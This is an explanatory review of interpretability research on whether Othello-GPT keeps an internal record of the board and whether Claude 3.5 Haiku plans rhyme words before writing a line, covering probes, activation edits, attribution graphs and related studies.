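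So the sceptics were probably right that Li's nonlinear probes were computing something, but the probes only had to compute this one small step. The model had already tracked the flips, which is much harder. A linear probe can't do that tracking itself because, as Mitchell notes, it isn't powerful enough to turn a compressed list of moves into a board.

Nanda and colleagues also found support for the new labels in how the model handles earlier moves. Some attention heads draw only on moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's moves. Right after the first layer's attention step, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, which is easy because a square never becomes empty again once it has been played. The activations also indicate which discs the latest move flipped.

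A linear probe gives a direction in the activations for "this square is mine", and the researchers made the edit by adding a multiple of that direction at each layer. These edits needed no gradient descent and worked at least as well as edits that used it. After the researchers changed a disc's owner, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they removed a disc by adding the direction for "empty", it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

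This changed Mitchell's mind about the probes. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the new claims and failed, and she wrote that she had been "quite impressed" by the paper and still was. She gives no details of the attempts, so they add little evidence, but the new experiment did meet her original, specific objection. She still thought no one had proven that the model's record of the board is as abstract and easy to use as a person's mental picture of the game, partly because later work suggested that the model computes it with many local rules.

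### How much of the board is easy to guess

A probe can get much of the board right without any information about flips. To measure how much, Garg gave a separate classifier for each square a few facts about the moves: whether anyone had played there, which player, how long ago, and how far into the game it was. The classifiers received nothing from inside Othello-GPT. Garg then trained new probes on the model's activations and compared the results.

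| Basis for the answer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of discs, ignoring flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 74% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe on the activations | 89% | 98% |

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the 81% of the classifier that ignored flips, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between 81% and a perfect score. That gap is due to flips, so this is the best measure so far of how much the model computes beyond where discs were placed. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white did worse than Li's, probably because he trained it on far fewer positions, about 4,700 per square.

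*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), by a team that includes two researchers from the 2023 study, examines how the model's record of the board is organised. A linear probe separately learns 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. The researchers trained a probe that had to build every direction from two parts, one for the square and one for the state. It reached 99% accuracy with just over half as many adjustable numbers. The parts for the squares form a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible, although nobody had given the model or the probe a map.

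Lee and colleagues also used the new probe to change several squares at once, and the model's predictions still matched the edited board with almost no errors. A record with this structure is much more like a board than like a list of 192 separate facts.

### Small models and late games

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello models and found much the same pattern. In an eight-layer model, linear probes were 99.5% accurate when pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", and about 75% accurate when they were labelled black and white. One of their much smaller models, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time.

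Linear probes could also read most of the board from the one-layer models, with roughly 90% accuracy. But when the researchers edited this representation of the board, the predicted moves did not change accordingly, which indicates that these models did not use it. A four-layer model did use it.

*MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition from interpretability research, under which a representation counts as a world model if it holds enough information to recover the hidden state behind the data, which in Othello is the board. A one-layer model comes fairly close to meeting this definition, even though its record of the board seems to have no effect on its moves. A stricter definition, which requires the model to use the representation, excludes it.

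Even the full-sized model may not always rely on its record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating this record and then using it to predict legal moves. To check this order, Nanda and colleagues found, for each position, the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the model's top moves were all legal. Early in the game, the board usually came first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, increasingly often towards the end.

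A likely reason is that most of the few squares still empty late in the game are legal moves, so the model can often find one without computing the full board. The probes also became less accurate in late positions. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had stopped computing the full board because it had an easier method, or had learned an easier method because it couldn't compute the full board reliably.

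Late in the game, the model still relies at least partly on its record of the board. When Nanda's team edited that record in positions after move 30, the model's predictions followed the edited board, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Hazineh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. But they edited only one layer at a time, while Nanda's team edited every layer, so other layers could have restored the original board in Hazineh's experiments. The model probably combines its record of the board with simpler clues late in the game.

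### Seven larger and differently built models

Almost all of this work concerns one small network or close copies of it. However, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Some have billions of weights. Yuan and Søgaard trained each model both from scratch and from a version already trained on ordinary text.

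With the full set of random games, all seven models chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games, the rate was still between about 8% and 17%, so learning the rules from moves alone takes a lot of data. Earlier training on text did not consistently help and often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3% to 6% of the results were wrong even after the full training.

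To avoid the problems with probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. They gave two models the same partial game, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear transformation that would align the two sets. One version of the method learned the transformation from matched pairs of activations from 1,000 games, while the other learned it without any information about which activations matched. After the transformation, the similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%.

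Their abstract says that all the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", which the paper explains as the ability to identify the right positions on a board without any training that links moves to boards. But the method only measures how similar two models are, without comparing either one to a board. The highest similarity the paper reports is 97.2%, and none of its tables gives a figure of 99% for identifying positions.

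High similarity doesn't require the models to track the board either. A model's last layer prepares its move probabilities, so two models that give high probability to the same moves should have similar activations there, however they computed them. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each. After that much training on random games, they still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity did not come from reliably tracking the board.

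The paper also shows examples in which the square whose numbers inside the model are most similar to those of the predicted move is next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learn something about the layout, but does not show whether they track the colours of the discs. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence considerably stronger than that of the earlier studies, but they did not read the colours of the squares from the models' internal numbers, or edit those numbers to see whether the moves changed. Their results show that many kinds of language model can learn to make legal moves, but not whether those models track the board as Othello-GPT does.

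## Is that a model of the game or a large set of local rules?

Probes show that Othello-GPT has a record of the board, but they don't show how the network computes that record from a list of moves. It might apply one general flipping rule everywhere, as a person would, or combine many narrow rules, each about a few particular squares. Researchers who examined individual parts of the network found mostly narrow rules, and some commentators took this to mean that the network has no world model.

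### Rules about a few squares

In July 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on Othello-GPT's neurons. A neuron is a unit that adds up its inputs with different weights and responds when the total is high enough. Each layer of the network has 2,048 of them.

One neuron near the start of the network follows a rule about four squares in a line from the edge of the board. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. Every move has to capture something, and a disc on the edge can capture in only a few directions, so the move probably captured B4 and C4 with the help of a disc on D4. But the capture may have run in another direction. Lin's team found that the neuron also responds when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and that later layers then correct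 the mistake.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* quotes another of the rules, which says that B4 is empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves. This is correct when someone plays A4 but becomes wrong if someone plays B4 later.

Many unreliable rules can together produce a reliable answer. Suppose 15 rules each identify the owner of a disc correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. Othello-GPT's rules aren't independent, and the network adds up their effects instead of counting votes, but errors can still cancel out. Lin's team saw signs of this, because the network's estimate for a square often rose and fell from layer to layer before it settled.

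The later layers contain a different kind of neuron. The team counted 1,036 lines along which a capture can make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of enemy discs captured. In three of the later layers, they found neurons that detect about 75% of these lines almost without error, and about 91% by a looser standard. "Heuristic" is a misleading name for these neurons, because one that responds exactly when a certain line makes a move legal is applying the rules of Othello correctly to that line. A full set of them would implement the whole rule for legal moves, case by case.

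Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps predict legal moves because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves and are more often legal later. Li's crow might have relied on the same kind of surface pattern, so Othello-GPT seems to use such patterns alongside its record of the board. Lin's team's best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

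### Finding the rules automatically

In November 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, the researchers trained a tree to predict the neuron's response from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) in the sixth of the eight layers, the neuron's tree explained more than 70% of the variation in its response. The other neurons may follow longer rules or make sense only in groups.

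The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

A narrower test checked whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, the researchers switched off the neurons that should respond when one particular line makes a move there legal. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. This is good evidence that the neurons are specific to particular lines. But nearly all of the model's top-ranked moves were still legal, so something else in the network was also supporting them. The paper mentions one candidate, a mechanism described by Jim Maar that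 carries changes of ownership forward from move to move and does not consist of local rules.

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether the network has several records of the board. They took the activations, removed the directions their linear probe used, and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, no better than chance with three possible answers. So at the layer they tested, there is only one record that a linear probe can read, however many rules contribute to it.

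Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* says that today's AI systems appear to learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". It compares them to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant, and says that researchers looking for a coherent Othello board find only disconnected parts. This fairly describes the model's neurons but not its record of the board, because a linear probe reads almost all 64 squares correctly from a single layer.

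### An orrery or a set of epicycles

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell concludes from several definitions in the literature that a world model captures something causal and abstract about the world, beyond a large set of statistical associations, and can be used without too much work. She later adds that one should ask how far such a model would help a system adapt to new situations.

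She also uses a scale from MIT professor Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. A simulator that includes gravity can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

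Mitchell thinks that if Lin's team is right, Othello-GPT is more like the ancient astronomer Ptolemy's system than like an orrery. Ptolemy predicted where planets would appear by assuming that they moved on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres moved along larger circles. His predictions were fairly good, but his system was complicated and wrong about how the planets move.

Othello-GPT does well on the first of Mitchell's criteria. Editing the board record changes the predicted moves, and she accepts this as evidence that the record is causal.

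The record is also fairly easy to use, since finding out who owns a square takes only a few weighted sums. The calculation that produces the record is much less compact, using thousands of neurons for a game whose rules fit in a paragraph. Mitchell's comparison with epicycles fits this calculation better than it fits the record.

The evidence on abstraction is mixed. The same flipping rule applies everywhere on the board, but the network has separate neurons for separate squares. However, Lee and colleagues found that the directions for the 64 squares share a common structure. *MetaOthello* tested abstraction more directly by training a network on ordinary Othello and on a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's records of the two games were almost identical after a single rotation of the activations, so they did not depend on which token stood for which square.

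It is less clear whether the network represents the rules themselves. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, captured nothing or was out of turn. The probes worked, so this information can be decoded, but the researchers did not test whether the model uses it.

On the last point, adaptability, Mitchell expects that Othello-GPT could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board, but she cites no test of this. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa come closer to testing what a model can do outside its usual task.

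### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. It describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

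Two tests therefore use longer continuations. The first starts with two different sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The model generates 30 continuations of one sequence, and the test checks whether it would also accept every move in them after the other sequence. A move counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The second test starts with sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal in only one of those states, and the test measures how many of these the model accepts in the right state and rejects in the other.

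The team applied these tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "east". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering. The team also tested the two Othello models that Li's team had trained.

They then added detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's chosen turn or move with a different legal one, picked at random. The table gives the share of routes or games that remained valid throughout.

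| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% chance of a detour per step | Valid, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
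| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The last row shows the Othello-GPT that people usually cite, which passes almost perfectly. Whatever collection of rules it contains, its behaviour is consistent with a single game of Othello, even after moves it did not generate. The model trained on championship games fails both tests, although its next moves are nearly always legal.

Press accounts have blurred this difference. Quanta reports that the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, but they only replaced individual turns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. But the model trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced at random, and 74% when three quarters were.

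Vafa told MIT that random play exposes a model to the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. That is plausible, but the models trained on random routes or games also had more data, which might explain part of the improvement. The random-wandering model trained on 91 million routes and the shortest-route model on 2.9 million. The Othello model trained on random games also had far more data than the championship one.

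The 50% score for random wandering is harder to interpret, because one wrongly rejected turn anywhere in 30 continuations counts as a failure. If a model wrongly rejected 1 turn in 2,000, and each continuation had 50 turns, it would fail about half the time. Vafa's team addressed this by drawing the map implied by the model's routes, which had streets pointing in impossible directions. A map drawn from correct routes with the same number of random errors added was much more accurate.

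But *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a later study, looked inside the same model and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. It used interventions to show that the model relies on this map. In unfamiliar situations, the signal for the current intersection becomes weaker, and signals for other intersections interfere and promote illegal turns. So a model can have a good map and still give bad directions because it represents its current location poorly. Tests of output alone can't distinguish these errors from errors caused by a bad map.

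Vafa and colleagues also gave chat models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. This suggests that larger networks, like small ones, can do a task without having a consistent model of it, although GPT-4 is now old.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law that causes them. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

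They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the correct values for our own solar system. Its other predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

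The test is harder than it looks, because the path of a light planet around a heavy star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. To try to allow for this, the training data included two correct force values from each test system, so that only the distance changed within a system. The formulas were still wrong, and results were similar for pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

So a network can predict the next item almost perfectly without learning the law that produced the data. The task did not require that law, since a repeating orbit can be continued from its shape. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the failure as unexplained and looks for its cause in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends to learn when several would fit the data.

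The 2025 paper also tested networks trained on Othello, though not Othello-GPT itself. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labelled lists of moves. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. The researchers suggest that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

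This result is weaker evidence against a model of the game than it appears, because the test used only openings of up to ten moves and very few examples. When the researchers trained the networks on a larger set of games to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without it. The legal moves alone aren't enough to count the discs, so the network must have had useful information about the board beyond what its original task required. It didn't readily use that information in the test with random labels.

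### Can local rules add up to a model?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the record of the board and the method of computing it as the same thing. Many small rules can produce a usable record, just as a dozen employees with different habits can maintain a correct stock list that their manager orders from. So Lin's findings do not undo the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board.

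The structure of the network also makes local rules likely. A person can follow a game by updating the board after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to process all the moves, so, as Lin's team noted, it cannot go through them one by one. It has to do much of the work in parallel, with separate units for separate parts of the board. Even a tidy algorithm implemented this way would look like a large set of local checks, so finding such checks does not rule out a more general organisation.

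*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, goes further and treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. It argues that a network never given the rules must have internalised some of their regularities to predict legal moves so well. That is true, but a thousand separate line detectors would also capture those regularities. The case for a model of the board is much stronger than the case for a general grasp of the rules.

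Mitchell thinks that humans, too, probably use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. She suspects that we have to abstract more because our memory and energy are limited and our surroundings change, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. If she is right, finding local rules in a network would not by itself distinguish it from a brain, but the network might rely on them more and cope less well with something new. This is a guess about both humans and networks, and the Othello experiments don't test it.

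### Tests on a new board or with new rules

A general flipping rule and a set of local rules make different predictions about unfamiliar games. Someone who understands Othello can play on a 10×10 board immediately, but Othello-GPT cannot, because its vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares. To test it, researchers would have to add the tokens, train it further, and measure how many games it needed compared with a new network. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *AlphaViT* (2024) reports that training on small boards carries over to larger ones with further training, but its system, unlike Othello-GPT, was designed to play well and to accept boards of different sizes.

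*MetaOthello* tested changed rules by training networks on 20 million games of ordinary Othello mixed with 20 million games of a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line. The network used largely the same internal record of the board for both games. Editing this record with directions learned from one game changed the predicted moves in the other almost as reliably as using that other game's own directions.

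A small group of components in the middle of the network determined which game's rules it applied. The researchers tested this on lists of moves that fit both games, measuring the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one of them. Moves legal in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of that probability. Adjusting the components could raise this share to 68% or reduce it to 1%. This suggests that the board record is partly separate from the rules for updating it, which is more organisation than "a bag of heuristics" implies.

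But the network was trained on millions of games under both sets of rules, so the experiment doesn't show that it can adapt to rules it wasn't trained on. A better test would take a network trained only on ordinary Othello and train it further on games with the new flipping rule, using examples from only one half of the board. A network with a general rule for flipping should start to apply the new version on the other half too, while one with separate rules for different squares should keep flipping discs there in the old way.

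## Does Claude choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhyme before it writes the line at least some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words in its activations before it began the second line of a couplet, and when they changed those words, the model wrote a different line to fit. But they found such words in only about half of the poems they examined. Other researchers had already looked for signs that models represent words beyond the next one.

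### Signs of looking ahead before 2025

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked in *Future Lens* whether the activations at a single token contain information about words after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model that continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activations at "in" from one layer and pasted them into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then produced "New York City", the information must have come from the pasted activations, because the new prompt doesn't mention a place.

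The most successful version used a ten-token prompt trained to bring this information out. With it, the model's choice for the token after next matched its original choice more than 48% of the time. The test supplied the next token, so the model already had "New", for example, when it had to produce "York". A table of word pairs given the same token was right only 20.1% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about later words, at least in fairly predictable text. The test didn't cover less predictable text because the researchers only used places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

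This doesn't explain why the information is there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even if it is useless for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and this happens to help later as well. The result may look the same in both cases.

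Wu's team wrote out how ordinary training can reward preparation. Let ℓⱼ be the penalty at position j, and θᵢ the network's weights as it uses them at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms where j is greater than i reward the network for computing something at position i that helps later. Wu's team removed those terms, leaving only the ones where j equals i, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier positions, but training never rewards it for preparing anything there. How far it falls short of a normally trained model measures how much preparation helps.

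The first test was an artificial task in which preparing should help a great deal. The network received a series of numbers and usually had only to repeat the current one. Occasionally it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers, which is very hard for a two-layer network to do all at once. The task is much easier if the network computes each sine when the number arrives, before the result is of any use. The normally trained network computed the sines early even when only one answer in a hundred required the sum. It had an error score of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

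The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. For a small GPT-2, the average penalty was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so normal training typically made the correct token about 13% more probable. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33. Wu's team concluded that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs. But preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tried, with 2.8 billion weights.

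In a later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on children's stories and found a larger disadvantage for myopic models, which had a penalty of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal ones. They also found preparation in a model trained on Othello. The model records squares that have no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than the others. It records them partly because later predictions influence its training.

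Rofin's team then examined Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they measured whether removing it mainly affected the next prediction or later ones, and whether the feature helped a linear probe read tokens up to five places further ahead. The features with relatively more effect on later predictions helped the probe less. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that breadcrumbs, rather than planning, make later words readable.

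That may well be true of ordinary text on average, where a model can prepare for what follows without storing the later words themselves. But in a rhyming couplet, the first line severely limits how the second can end, while leaving the words before that ending fairly open. This makes couplets a good place to look for evidence that a model represents a particular later word in advance, which an average over web pages could easily miss.

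### A more readable copy of the network

The neurons in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can learn little about what the model is doing from a list of active neurons. Lindsey's team got around this with a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the neurons in every layer. Training rewarded accuracy and penalised having many features active at once. About a hundred are active at each token, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. People then labelled features by looking at the passages in which they were active. Replacing the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model" that people can partly read.

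The copy is imperfect. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best copy chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The tests excluded easier prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the copy and the original at each step. They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original. The copy's output then matches exactly, but some of it comes from corrections that nobody can interpret.

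From this corrected copy, the team draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one particular output. Each arrow has a size:

influence of feature s on feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is how active feature s is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. If a "rabbit" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "rabbit" as output, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that feature's input. The total input is the sum of the contributions from all the arrows that point to that feature.

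Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about Claude, based on a copy of it, so they test it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

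### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Given the line that ends in "grab it", Claude took the most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could produce such a line by improvising, writing whatever makes sense and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, choosing a rhyme first and then writing a line that leads to it. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise. If it did, the graph for "rabbit" should have had one path for meaning and another for sound, meeting just before the last word.

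They found instead that much of the influence on "rabbit" passed through the line break, which is a token of its own. The main steps were these:

| Place in the text | What is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "it", at the end of the first line | Features for that token | Features for rhymes with "it", "et" or "eet" |
| Line break | Features for "rabbit" and "habit" | Features used later in the line |
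| Just before "like" | Features for making a comparison | "like" |
| Just before the last word | Features for producing "rabbit" | "rabbit" |

The full graph also contains features for an "ab" sound, as in "grab", which helps explain why both candidate endings share more than a final syllable with the first line. Both were active before Claude wrote any of the second line.

The model might have stored "rabbit" and not used it until the last word, which would not be planning in the sense used here. The team therefore drew a second graph, for the word "like". It showed that the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted the comparison features, which in turn promoted "like". This makes sense, because a comparison lets a line about a man's hunger end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited the ending "habit".

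The result for "like" is at least as important as the one for "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (2026), a later study of rhyming in other models, calls this experiment pioneering and requires both kinds of evidence before describing a model as planning: the model must represent the later word in advance, and that representation must shape the words leading up to it.

### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and had Claude write the whole line again, it usually wrote a sensible line ending in "habit". The graph had already shown "habit" as the other candidate. If the edit had merely disrupted the model, there would be no reason to expect that word in particular.

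The team also inserted a word unrelated to the poem. In a different poem, they had found a feature for "green" that is active wherever the word appears, even misspelled. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at the line break, Claude wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. For each such experiment, they generated 500 lines and counted how often each ending occurred.

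They then made the same edit at each of the other tokens in turn. The edit changed the probability of the last word only when made at the line break. A feature that made "green" more likely wherever it was active should also have worked in the middle of the line, so the model seems to retrieve the planned word specifically from the line break.

To see whether this worked more generally, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The paper prints several successes, including these:

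| First line | Claude's own second line | Inserted word | New second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | green | And all the world is wet and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Whose responses were never flawed | green | who tried to be helpful and green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | rabbit | Soft and slow like a timid hare. |

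The first new line reads as deliberate, since rain does make the world wet and green and nothing before the last word seems out of place. The second is forced. "Helpful and green" is an odd description of a chatbot, and the model appears to have written half of a normal line before adding the required word.

The third line is counted as a success even though it ends in "hare". The count may have been generous, or the feature may represent the animal more than the word, in which case "planned word" is slightly too specific a name for it. Either way, the comparison "like a timid", which was not in the original line, clearly sets up an animal.

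### What strong edits can prove

If researchers activate Claude's internal representation of "green" before it starts a line, and the line ends in "green", this shows that Claude can write towards a given word, but not that it normally chooses the last word first.

The insertion experiments have the same weakness, and the edits can be very strong. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. To insert one, they may have to make it far more active than it would ever be in normal use. In an experiment on antonyms in the same paper, they needed six times the natural strength, which they called unnatural. As with the first Othello edits, the network may end up in a state it would never reach by itself.

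The 70% success rate is therefore evidence that Claude can take a word supplied at the line break, even one that breaks the rhyme, and write a line that ends with it. It is hard to see how a model that planned no further than the next word could do this, or why it would have learned to respond to a word in that position if it never put one there. But the figure does not measure how often Claude plans its rhymes when nobody interferes.

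The unedited run is better evidence of what Claude normally does. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the graph shows them contributing to "like" and "rabbit" at their natural strength. The graph describes a copy of Claude, while the edits change Claude itself but are artificially strong. I find the two much more convincing together than either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weakness and they agree about the words, the place and the effect on the middle of the line.

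### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found planned words in only about half of the poems. The replacement model may have no feature for the word Claude planned, or Claude may not have planned one. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right, so Claude might plan nearly all of its rhymes or only about half.

Counting prompts of every kind, the team got satisfying insight from the graphs in about a quarter of cases, and the published examples come from that quarter. One such example is enough to prove that planning occurs, but not that it is typical, because the examples were selected from the successes. The paper also reports that several mechanisms nearly always work in parallel, so Claude may well check meaning and sound again at the last word, as the team had first expected.

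Because the copy takes its attention patterns from the original, a graph can show that information about "rabbit" moved from the line break to later words, but not why those words drew on the line break. Ameisen and colleagues describe their checks as very coarse. They typically change several features at once, try the edit at different layers and use the layer with the largest effect. The copy and the original respond similarly one layer after an edit but differ more over later layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than short ones.

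*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a related problem with this type of copy. In a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew, the copy could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones. It still produced the right output, but it misrepresented how the toy model got there, and the penalty for using many features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. If the problem affects the rhyme graph, Claude's actual steps between "it" and "rabbit" may differ from those in the diagram, but the changes in Claude's own output would still need explaining.

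The study also leaves open whether Claude learned to prepare its rhymes in advance or whether the preparation is a by-product of predicting the next word. A line that ends in "rabbit" tends to begin differently from one that ends in "habit", so representing the ending could help a little with the very next word. A model trained only to make each next-word prediction, with no reward for helping later ones, might therefore still represent the ending. Testing this would require training a comparable model that way and giving it couplets. The answer would explain where the planning came from, but in either case Claude would be using the later word to choose the earlier ones.

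### The same couplet in a newer model

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot and the rabbit with a different method and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as a round trip. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a short text about it. A second copy receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for making

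‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, where h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

At the line break after "grab it", the text for Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and also "habit". But the training doesn't check whether these texts are true, and this one contained invented details, such as a line about wearing a white jacket. Anthropic advises reading them for their themes and confirming any finding by other means.

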